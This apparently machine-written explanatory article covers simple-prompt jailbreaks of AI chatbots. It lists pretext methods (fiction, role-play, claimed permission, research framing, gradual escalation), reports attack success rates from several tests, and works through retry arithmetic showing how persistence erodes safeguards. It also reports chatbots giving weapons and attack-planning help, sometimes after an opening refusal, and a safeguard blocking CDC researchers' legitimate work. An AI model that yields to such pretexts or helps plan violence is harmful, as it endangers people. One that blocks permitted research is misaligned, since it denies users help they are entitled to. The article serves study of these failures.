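# Simple-prompt jailbreaks of AI chatbots and the dual-use help they release

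## What chatbot safeguards are and what makes a jailbreak simple

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI chatbot to give help that its safeguards should withhold. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can then explain chemistry, write software or draft a letter. Some of that knowledge would also help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures inside the model or around it to stop it from giving harmful help. Some jailbreaks take a great deal of computing to find, but others are just a few sentences of ordinary language in which the user claims an innocent purpose, such as a game or a research project. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech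 Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse.

### The layers a request passes

The first layer is the usage policy, a set of written rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect from 20 November 2026, forbids users to develop, procure or use weapons, or to break into other people's systems. It also forbids circumventing the safeguards and "unsolicited safety testing", so even a person who tries a jailbreak out of curiosity breaks the rules. The policy can't block anything by itself, but engineers work from it when they build the other layers, and the company relies on it when it closes an account.

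In refusal training, which happens before release, the developer trains the model on example requests, some invented and some from real conversations, until it declines the forbidden ones, or gives only the safe part of an answer, and still helps with the rest. These aims conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available), gives scores for both. On the most severe biology requests, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe answers, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On harmless biology requests, its score for avoiding over-refusal, which means declining legitimate requests, fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Training also can't cover every possible wording, and people who write jailbreaks look for the wordings it missed.

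Classifiers are separate models that screen prompts or answers and can block them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes two stages. A fast model first checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or computer security. If it does, a slower model classifies the threat the answer poses, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. For sensitive uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the main model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the text until another check clears it. In biology, the company trains the refusals and the classifiers separately so that a weakness in one is less likely to recur in the other.

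Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude. When one flags a problem, the system can steer the answer instead of blocking it, by adding instructions to the background text that guides the model. Anthropic acknowledged in 2026 that the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 would continue to block some benign or borderline uses out of caution.

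The last layer, account monitoring, tracks a user's behaviour over time. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it to closer automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company can then suspend or ban the user, or take a milder step. It can make the model's refusals stricter for that account, or invite the user to apply for verified access, which gives identified and vetted people help that the public does not get. Anthropic summarises individual exchanges and analyses the summaries, which lets its staff notice activity that looks harmful only in aggregate. Without monitoring across exchanges, a user could avoid detection by splitting a harmful project into steps that each look innocent.

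### What goes missing outside the chat window

Many people use the same models inside other companies' products. These products send text to the model and receive answers through an application programming interface (API), and the AI developer may never learn who typed a request. Refusal training still works here, but account-level safeguards are weakened the most. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for API customers, explains that if requests from a customer's organisation repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation. The customer can attach an identifier to each of its users so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the rest, but these identifiers are "recommended but not required". Even with identifiers, a blocked person can return under a new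 account unless the customer prevents it. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* also suggests that customers use user identifiers.

Some filters are off unless the customer turns them on. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide for the Gemini API, lists five that customers can adjust, including one for dangerous content and one for jailbreak prompts. All five are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because, according to the guide, the model's own behaviour is safe enough for most uses. When turned on, a filter blocks text based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be, so a request with a small chance of enabling something terrible may pass. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes other protections that customers cannot turn off, which cover harms including child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

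A downloaded model has almost none of these safeguards around it. Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes closed models from open-weight ones by who keeps control. The developer of a closed model can update it, restrict it or withdraw it, and can see who uses it for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, alter and pass on, and no one can recall it. The classifiers and account checks do not come with the file, so whoever runs the model has to rebuild them or do without. The refusal training does come with it, but someone with the right skills may be able to undo it by retraining the model, and would then not need a jailbreak. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, which covers the company's own open-weight models, warns that determined attackers could retrain them to get past refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add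 safeguards nor revoke access.

### Simple jailbreaks and the other kinds

OpenAI defines jailbreaks as prompts "designed to circumvent model refusal training and elicit harmful assistance". This definition is a little narrow, because a jailbreak of a deployed chatbot has to get past every active safeguard, which may include classifiers as well as refusal training.

Some attacks require resources that few people have. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time (about 80 years on a single chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. One of its methods was optimisation, in which a program repeatedly alters a prompt and keeps the changes that bring it closer to success. GAO describes a related automated attack, in which two or more AI systems rewrite a harmful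 request and judge the results until a version gets through. Other attackers work on the model's internals, which requires access to its parameters.

A simple-prompt jailbreak is written in ordinary language, and the person who types it needs no code and little skill. "Simple" refers to the effort of using the prompt, so a long, clever prompt that a stranger worked out and posted online is still simple for the person who pastes it into a chat window.

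Disguise works because, as GAO puts it, generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones. Most simple jailbreaks supply a pretext, an innocent setting or purpose for the request. GAO's overview covers assumed roles and gradual escalation, and cases from 2025 and 2026 add the rest of this list:

- Fiction or game: the user presents the request as part of a story or a video game.
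- Assumed role: the user asks the model to play a character to whom the usual limits do not apply.
- Claimed permission: the user says that the owner of a system, or some authority, has approved the work.
- Research purpose: the user says that the answer will serve a study.
- Gradual escalation: the user begins with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps, a method that GAO lists under the name Crescendo.

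Gradual escalation is the only one of these methods that doesn't require the user to claim anything. People also combine the methods, and GAO notes that role-playing still succeeds, particularly when used with other techniques.

*What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do…* (Gaulkin, 2023) recounted how, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers posted informal experiments in getting it to reveal dangerous information. The results were seldom alarming, but they showed that people could trick the model into doing what its designers had tried to prevent. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) described how jailbreaking became a hobby. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, ran a website where visitors posted jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. The word "jailbreak" came from removing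 restrictions from iPhones. ChatGPT at that time declined to explain how to pick a lock, but did so for users who first asked it to play a villain. The same role-play worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 with stronger restrictions, and the company warned, suspended or banned users who persisted. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology expected "sort of a race", in which old jailbreaks would stop working and people would find new ones.

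### Two senses of dual use

Much of the help that jailbreaks release is dual use, a term with an older, legal sense and a wider one. The legal sense comes from export control. The European Union's regulation (2021) defines dual-use items as items, including software and technology, "which can be used for both civil and military ...". The definition includes anything that could help someone design, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, lists electronics, lasers and navigation equipment among the controlled goods.

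The same regulation also covers technical assistance to recipients outside the EU, including instruction and advice given electronically. A provider who knows that its assistance with a listed item will be used for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon must notify the authorities, who decide whether the assistance needs a licence. There are some exceptions, such as for information already in the public domain. Exporters who apply for a licence must name the end user and the end use, and must keep records for five years. Export control therefore depends on knowing who will receive an item or assistance and what they will use it for, but a chatbot usually has only the user's own account of both.

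In biology and computer security, "dual use" has a broader meaning. It covers knowledge that helps both legitimate and harmful work, whether or not the military is involved. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described much advanced use as dual use because the queries that benefit security professionals and biologists could also serve attackers. For example, defenders and intruders both have to find a flaw in a program before they can fix or exploit it. OpenAI sets its limits by degree. It allows security education and the search for flaws in code when a human leads the work, but prohibits long autonomous searches for flaws and chained attacks against live systems that belong to others.

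Suppose someone who has lost the key to a garden shed asks a chatbot how to open a padlock without it. Someone planning to steal a neighbour's bicycle asks the same question in the same words. If the model refuses both, the owner gets no help, but if it answers both, it also helps the thief. Asking for a reason does little to help, because the thief can easily claim to own the shed, and a false explanation looks the same as an honest one.

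### Compliance rate, attack success rate and uplift

The compliance rate is the share of test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Whether a high rate is good depends on the requests. OpenAI reports that when the biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, a compliance rate of 17.1%, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

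The attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain the withheld help, and it depends heavily on which attempts a study includes and how it scores them. In one of OpenAI's tests with high-risk biology prompts, the rate was 94.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.7% for Astra. OpenAI had generated the prompts with attacker models whose task was to defeat its earlier models, and it ran the test without the classifiers that protect the real product. For GPT-5.6, the company also used a much stricter score that is not comparable with these rates, the share of computer-security tasks that an attacker could finish with all safeguards running. On that score, the best universal jailbreak from its automated search reached 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI added further defences.

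Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available sources, such as a search engine. One can write it as a difference:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with other sources only)

Here P is a probability, and success means completing the actual task, such as a laboratory procedure. To estimate uplift, researchers need a comparison group that works without the model, which compliance rates and attack success rates don't include. Suppose a model answers all of 100 dangerous questions with material found in any library. Its compliance rate is 100%, but its uplift is close to zero. Another model might refuse 99 of the questions but answer the last by explaining the step at which amateurs always fail. Its compliance rate is only 1%, but its uplift could be large. Attack success rates have the same limitation, because they count the answers a model gives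 without measuring how much those answers help. SecureBio similarly noted, about its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, that answers counted as non-refusals can differ substantially in risk.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI tries to judge uplift over the whole path from idea to weapon and worries less about any single answer, because it assumes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help at many steps. Uplift was already a concern before GPT-4's release, when Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations tested the model for OpenAI. She told Gaulkin that she had looked for anything that made it "a lot more dangerous than, say, Google". She found its detailed, procedural answers a little novel but not alarming. However, no one had rigorously compared the model with other ways of finding the same information.

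## Chemical and biological weapons questions, in one prompt and over several turns

In October 2025, journalists used one short jailbreak to get past OpenAI's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons, which are among the subjects developers guard most closely. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) described hundreds of answers that the reporters had collected from four of the company's models, on subjects including homemade explosives, chemical agents, nuclear bombs and ways to disguise a biological weapon. The reporters withheld the wording of the jailbreak because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the weakness in several of the models.

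### One prompt, four models

In each test the reporters asked a harmless question, sent the jailbreak, and then asked for something the model would normally refuse. The results therefore measure how well each model resisted one attack. Some of the final questions were about other crimes, such as defrauding a bank, so the success rates include more than weapons questions.

Two of the models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, ran inside ChatGPT. The jailbreak worked on o4-mini in 93% of tests and on GPT-5-mini in 49%. The other two, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, are open-weight models that mainly developers and researchers use. Together they gave clear instructions in 243 of 250 tests (97.2%).

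The open-weight models answered at a high rate, but they may not be able to answer weapons questions well, because OpenAI had filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, out of their training data. Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, read ten of gpt-oss-120b's answers about biological weapons for NBC News. She found that individual steps often looked correct, but that they seemed to come from different sources and were unlikely to work together.

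GPT-5, ChatGPT's flagship model at the time, refused in all 20 of its tests. A model that failed on one attempt in ten would still refuse 20 times in a row about 12% of the time, so these results don't rule out occasional failures. The reporters also tried the jailbreak on the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok, with questions about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All of them declined, though a different prompt might have worked.

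When ChatGPT users reached a usage limit, ChatGPT automatically switched them from GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, a weaker model that is faster and cheaper to run. The limit was 10 messages every five hours for free users and 160 every three hours for Plus subscribers. A free user could therefore get a refusal from GPT-5 and, a few messages later, ask the same question of GPT-5-mini, on which the jailbreak worked about half the time. Users could also select o4-mini, an older model that some still preferred.

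NBC News sent its findings to OpenAI after the company invited people in August to submit vulnerabilities. A spokesperson replied that asking for help with mass harm violates OpenAI's usage policies, that the company constantly refines its models to address such risks, and that it regularly holds events like the August one to find weaknesses. OpenAI had put o4-mini through what it called its "most rigorous safety program" before releasing it that April. Sarah Myers West of AI Now, a group that campaigns for responsible uses of AI, concluded that companies "can't be left to do their own homework". The test supports her on one point, since a few reporters with one prompt found a weakness that remained after OpenAI's own checks.

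### Asking again

A user who gets a refusal can simply send the same prompt again. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all of k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

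P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For GPT-5-mini, p was 0.49. Three attempts would all fail with probability 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51, or about 0.13, so the chance of at least one success would be about 87%. The formula also shows how persistence wears down a much stronger safeguard:

| Success rate per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 87% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
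| 10% | 27% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |

To keep a user's chance of success below 5% over 100 attempts, a developer would need a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt, or one in 2,000. A test of 20 or even 250 attempts is far too small to confirm a rate that low.

However, real attempts are rarely independent, mainly because some questions are easier to get answered than others. Suppose GPT-5-mini always answered 49% of the reporters' questions and never answered the rest. Its overall rate would still be 49%, but repeating a refused question would never work. In a milder case, attempts might succeed 80% of the time on half of the questions and 18% of the time on the other half. The average would still be 49%, but three attempts at a randomly chosen question would produce an answer only about 72% of the time. Differences between questions always make the true chance lower than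 the formula's answer. NBC News didn't report how often a second attempt worked after a first had failed, which one would need to know to replace the 87% with a measured number.

The chance can also change from one attempt to the next. If the user continues in the same chat, the model's earlier refusal is part of its input and may make another refusal more likely. The company may also respond to repeated attempts by tightening the refusals for that account or closing it. But a user who rewords the request after each refusal may improve with practice, and then the formula underestimates the chance of success.

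A weapon would also take more than one answer. Suppose someone needs answers to ten separate questions, and each attempt has the same 49% chance of success, independent of the others. With three attempts at each question, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.87 to the tenth power, or about 24%. With five attempts at each, it rises to about 70%. Having to ask many questions is therefore much less of a barrier to a user who keeps retrying. Even then, the answers are useful only if they are correct, and a novice may not be able to tell whether they are.

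### Within five turns

A user can also adapt each message to the previous answer instead of repeating a prompt. Researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, used this approach to get information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They gradually steered the conversations around the models' restrictions and succeeded within five turns, each a message and its reply, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which drew on a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the Journal that no developer can completely protect a model from a sufficiently persistent user.

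The Next Web's headline puts an attack success rate of 88% beside this finding, but that number comes from a broader Cisco study published in May, which wasn't specifically about biology. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI on many kinds of harmful or unwanted output, including hate speech, profanity and content about murder. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. They also ran 1,456 conversations across the 15 models, with an average of almost five attacks in each. In the conversations, the attack success rate ranged from 7.9% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.3% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Seven of the results show how differently the models behaved:

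| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Cisco's test system applied its own rules to decide whether an attack had achieved its goal. Conley and Chang didn't recheck those judgements, and they caution against reading the success rates as measures of real harm. Cisco's team had also deliberately included prompts with high success rates, which makes the models look weaker than they would against ordinary misuse. The study tested the models without the filters and background instructions that surround a finished product, so ChatGPT's biology classifiers, for example, played no part in GPT-5.4's score.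 The Next Web's account of the biology test refers to the chatbots themselves, but it gives no success rate, number of conversations or scoring method. The evidence on biology therefore shows that the safeguards can fail within five turns, but not how often they do.

Most of the models in the table had much higher rates in conversations than with single prompts. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold. Amazon's three Nova models had lower rates in conversations, probably because the two sets of attacks differed in content and method as well as in the number of turns. Some of the increase for the other models may have the same cause. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* reported that an earlier Cisco test of open-weight models also found higher rates in conversations, from 25.86% for Google's model to 92.78% for one from the French company Mistral.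 Those rates were two to ten times higher than the ones for single prompts.

Smaller models don't always have weaker safeguards. NBC News found GPT-5-mini much easier to jailbreak than GPT-5, but in Cisco's May study, multi-turn attacks succeeded only about 12% of the time against GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, half the rate for the full GPT-5.4. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, also halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. Someone who uses Grok through another company's product may not know whether that company turned the mode on.

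### Why a conversation gets further

One reason is that a user can divide a forbidden request into parts that look harmless. A hotel receptionist who would refuse to give a stranger a guest's room number might still confirm that the guest has arrived, mention that she asked for a sea view, and later explain that only two rooms have one. Each answer seems harmless, but together they let the stranger narrow the search to two rooms. A safeguard that checks one message at a time has the same weakness, and account monitoring also misses the pattern if the user spreads the parts over several companies' chatbots.

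Earlier messages also affect how a language model answers later ones, because it bases each answer on all the text so far. If that text has given the model a role and contains several helpful answers on a subject, another helpful answer fits the pattern, even if the same question might look alarming at the start of a new chat. Of the five main strategies in Conley and Chang's conversations, role-play had the highest average success rate, at 29.9%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.0%. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy. For every strategy, the gap between the strongest and weakest models was at least 79 percentage points.

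In a conversation, the user can also often tell from a refusal which part of a request caused it, and can then remove that part, explain it differently or try another approach. Even a user who learns nothing from a refusal gets another attempt with each turn, so the arithmetic of repeated attempts applies here too.

Developers who test only single prompts can miss all of this. Conley and Chang point out that HarmBench, a widely used safety test covering 510 harmful behaviours, judges a model by its answer to one message. A model can do well on such a test and still give harmful answers over several turns, as GPT-5.4 did in Cisco's study. By 2024, OpenAI's internal tests had shown that extended questioning could get ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance, according to The Next Web's summary of the Journal's report.

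### What real users asked ChatGPT

Most public evidence about chatbots and biological weapons had come from people testing the chatbots. In 2023, the biologist Kevin Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's instructions were accurate and covered which raw materials to buy. Esvelt packed the unassembled pieces in a box, which a colleague took to a White House meeting on biological risks. He was an expert with a warning to deliver, so his test was weak evidence of what ordinary users ask.

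The Wall Street Journal's investigation, published on 25 July 2026, dealt with ordinary users. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarised its finding that in the summer of 2025, hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. Pearl took the report to imply that these were real uses of ChatGPT and not safety exercises, although the report didn't make this fully explicit.

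Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. Employees described some of the instructions as simple enough for a high school biology student to follow. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) described the answers in general as detailed and workable. The other accounts support a narrower claim, that hundreds of people asked and only some of them received accurate or step-by-step answers. An accurate answer also doesn't prove that the person could have carried out the work.

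These accounts don't describe how the users phrased their questions. Some may have used a jailbreak, but others may have asked directly and received an answer because the refusal training failed. If direct questions worked, OpenAI would need to fix the refusal training, since blocking known jailbreaks wouldn't have helped.

The questions increased after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT that summer. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that the company had internally rated GPT-5 high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding troubling answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers. OpenAI told the Journal that it designs its models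 to decline harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information.

### The bans and the decision not to report

OpenAI banned the users but didn't notify the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers such cases to law enforcement when it considers them credible, real-world dangers. In NBC News' report nine months earlier, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had described protections that included potentially alerting an employee or the police if a user seemed intent on harm. The two statements are consistent because both let the company judge how serious a user is.

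That judgement is difficult to make from text alone, and a company that reported every question about a toxin would send the police many innocent people's private conversations. But a ban does little to stop someone serious, who can move to another chatbot or download an open-weight model, and nobody outside the company will know that they asked. Police can look for other evidence of a plot, such as purchases or threats, which a chatbot company usually can't see. This is a good argument for reporting without waiting for near-certainty, at least when a user has asked for and received practical help with making a weapon.

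OpenAI could choose whether to report the users because no U.S. federal statute required it to, as CybersecAsia noted. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities within seven days. The most serious cases would go to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The duty covers biological and chemical threats, but reporting what a model can do doesn't necessarily require developers to identify everyone who asks it a dangerous question.

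In a joint letter, AI industry leaders also urged Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders for sequences that could help create a dangerous pathogen. This safeguard doesn't depend on chatbots, so it could stop someone who already had instructions, as long as they needed to buy the material. It would do less about poisons, the subject of most of the questions to ChatGPT, because many don't require synthetic DNA.

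### The block on CDC staff

Stricter refusals would reduce the number of dangerous answers, but they would also affect people who work to prevent disease. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's safeguards on Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. Rodents carry hantaviruses, which can cause severe illness in people. The Next Web doesn't specify what the researchers asked, whether the model itself refused or a classifier stopped the answer, or how long the problem lasted.

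The outbreak was probably the one on a cruise ship in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that experts were criticising the CDC for playing only a small part in the response and failing to send doctors timely alerts. Blaming Claude for this would be a mistake, because The Next Web doesn't connect the block with the agency's wider performance, and the researchers may have found the information elsewhere.

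The block during the outbreak was separate from the US government's earlier decision to cut off access to Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, disabled Claude for its employees after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*. That order was unrelated to pathogens and applied to all questions. By late April, a split court decision had barred Anthropic from new Pentagon contracts but allowed it to keep working with other agencies while the litigation continued, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). CDC staff may therefore have regained access to Claude by the time of the outbreak, and the safeguards could then have stopped particular questions.

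The evidence is too thin to conclude that OpenAI was too permissive and Anthropic too strict. The Journal's number for ChatGPT doesn't show how many dangerous questions the model refused, and the report about Claude doesn't show how many legitimate ones it answered. Both companies have to accept that their models will sometimes answer dangerous questions and refuse legitimate ones. Batalis told NBC News that a chatbot can't always distinguish a terrorist from a student researching how viruses spread in a subway car. She added that scientific papers include detailed methods so that others can repeat the work, and a chatbot has access to the same material.

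Unlike the student, CDC researchers can prove who they are, and a company could use that proof to give them verified access. But credentials wouldn't always be enough. In September 2026, Anthropic published five case studies of biological research with Claude that could have aided weapons development. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* described the users as researchers, and Anthropic banned accounts in response. McPhillips' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported that they had got around regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work. To admit the CDC and exclude such users, a company has to check where applicants are and what their work is for, as well as whether they are scientists.

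## Terrorism requests with and without an innocent pretext

The users in Anthropic's case studies disguised the purpose of their work, but such cases can't show how much the disguise helped. Measuring that requires sending a model the same request with and without the pretext. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, published a benchmark that tested 27 models this way. Its press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), reported that presenting an identical request as research raised the compliance rate from 17% to 42%.

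### How the testers built and scored the requests

The testers began with a list of about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI, and covered 26 of them in this first run with requests based on real cases. They framed the requests in three ways, with the user openly intending harm, giving no particular purpose, or claiming to be a researcher. All the requests were in English, and each model got one chance to answer, with no follow-up questions.

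Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight and four were closed. They came from companies in the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and ranged from models small enough to run on a home computer to large flagships. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers, or about 90 per model.

They counted full refusals separately from "hedged compliance", in which a model opens with a refusal and then supplies the content anyway. Full refusals made up 57% of the answers and hedged compliance 15%. A scoring program that read only the first sentence of each answer would count both as refusals, for a refusal rate of 72%.

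The testers also judged uplift by comparing each model's answer with what a competent person could have found in a similar time, which they gathered through automated web searches. About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond the search results. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went further than public sources, and nine of those gave one that was accurate and detailed enough to act on. These counts don't distinguish models that failed once from models that failed repeatedly.

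Even so, this method compares two texts, and no one tried to carry out a task with either, so the help may be less useful in practice than it appears. DW asked several researchers about this for *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Rueben Dass of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore pointed out that would-be terrorists can already find bomb-making information online fairly easily. He expected more attacks to involve AI but did not expect AI alone to make them succeed. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, conceded that a determined person will eventually find most information. He argued that chatbots make the search faster and easier, and that a manual is very different from "a bomb-making coach". Hadley's point about coaching is plausible, but a benchmark that allows only one question and one answer can't test it.

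### What the research pretext changed

If every request that succeeded with an openly harmful purpose would also have succeeded as research, then out of 100 requests, 17 needed no pretext, 25 succeeded only with one, and 58 failed either way. The pretext therefore helped, but most requests failed even with it. The 17 are hard to excuse because the model helped a user who had declared an intention to cause harm.

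The rise from 17% to 42%, however, compares admitting a bad purpose with claiming a good one. It leaves out requests that give no reason, although few people planning an attack would announce it to a chatbot, and a user who wants to avoid suspicion can simply not explain the request. Across all three versions, 43% of the answers were something other than a full refusal. If "compliance" covers all of those answers, the neutral requests must have succeeded more often than the research ones, because an average can't be higher than every one of its parts. If the testers used a narrower definition, this doesn't follow. Either way, someone who would otherwise have given no reason may gain much less than 25 points by claiming a good purpose, or nothing.

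The difference arises because safety training teaches a model both to help legitimate researchers and to refuse malicious users, and a claim of research brings these aims into conflict. It is reasonable to give the claim some weight, since most people who say they are researchers probably are. But anyone can make it, so relying on it mainly filters out attackers who are careless or unusually frank. The user's stated reason should make little difference when an answer would give real help with a bomb, and when it wouldn't, the model could usually answer without asking for a reason. Tech Against Terrorism recommends that developers test how their models respond to changes in stated intent, which takes little work because testers need only rewrite the part of the request that gives the purpose.

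### Which subjects and models were weakest

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (avoiding detection) and about planning and operations that AI agents would carry out. Developers seem to have trained their models most heavily to refuse the requests they expected.

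Part of this unevenness is reasonable. Cooks and hunters ask about knives and guns, buying a firearm is legal in many places, and a journalist protecting a source needs much of the same security advice as a terrorist, whereas almost no one needs to build a bomb at home. But differences in legitimate need don't explain the low refusal rate for improvised chemical weapons, which have no comparable everyday use.

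Tech Against Terrorism ranked Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, as the safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two Mistral models did worst among those with their safety training intact. Whether a model was open or closed didn't predict its rank. With only about 90 answers per model, chance could reorder models with similar results, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between the top and the bottom.

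The organisation calls its results a "deliberately conservative floor". That description is fair for a user who retries or continues the conversation, as in Cisco's tests. It is less clearly true of the chatbots most people use, because only four of the 27 models were closed and the averages therefore mostly describe open-weight models.

### When refusals are gone altogether

The benchmark included two open-weight models that outsiders had altered to remove their refusals, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. A pretext would help little with them, since it could add at most 11 percentage points to the first model's rate and nothing to the second's.

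Including these two models also makes the effect of a pretext on the others look smaller than it was. If every model received the same number of requests, the averages include all 27 models, and the altered models complied about equally often whatever the stated purpose, then the other 25 complied with about 11% of openly harmful requests and 38% of research ones. The research claim would then have multiplied their compliance rate by about three and a half, compared with two and a half for all 27. The main finding about uplift also holds without the altered models. Even if every answer from those two had been useful to an attacker, about 28% of the answers from the other 25 would have been too.

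A pretext is therefore most useful to someone who depends on a chatbot that a company runs and can monitor. Someone with a copy of a model whose refusals have been removed needs no pretext, but needs suitable hardware, which for the largest models is out of reach for most individuals. Removing the refusals can also make the model's other answers worse. So far, many violent users have apparently found ordinary chatbots good enough. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI assisted terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths, although the attacks might have succeeded without AI.

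### Chatbots that helped without a pretext

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN published a test in March 2026 that used no jailbreak. It covered ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes how researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and asked about places to attack and weapons to use in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, synagogue bombings and assassinations of politicians. They collected 720 responses, or 72 per chatbot.

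Like the GAO investigators who sought attack plans undercover, the testers hid who they were, but they did not try to seem harmless. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the testers put warning signs in their prompts, such as racist remarks, antisemitic ideas and the vocabulary of incels, an online subculture known for its hostility to women. These signs would have given an attentive adult good reason to stop helping.

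The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time on average and discouraged violence in only 12% of cases. Its title quotes one chatbot's parting words to a would-be school shooter. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Claude refused in 68% and Snapchat's My AI in 54%, according to a news story that MEXC republished. Claude refused about ten more times than My AI, out of 72 responses each, so chance could account for some of the difference.

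Claude also tried to talk users out of violence in 76% of its responses. That is higher than its refusal rate, so in some responses it discouraged the user without refusing. If the 12% is a simple average of the ten chatbots, the other nine discouraged violence in only about 5% of their responses on average.

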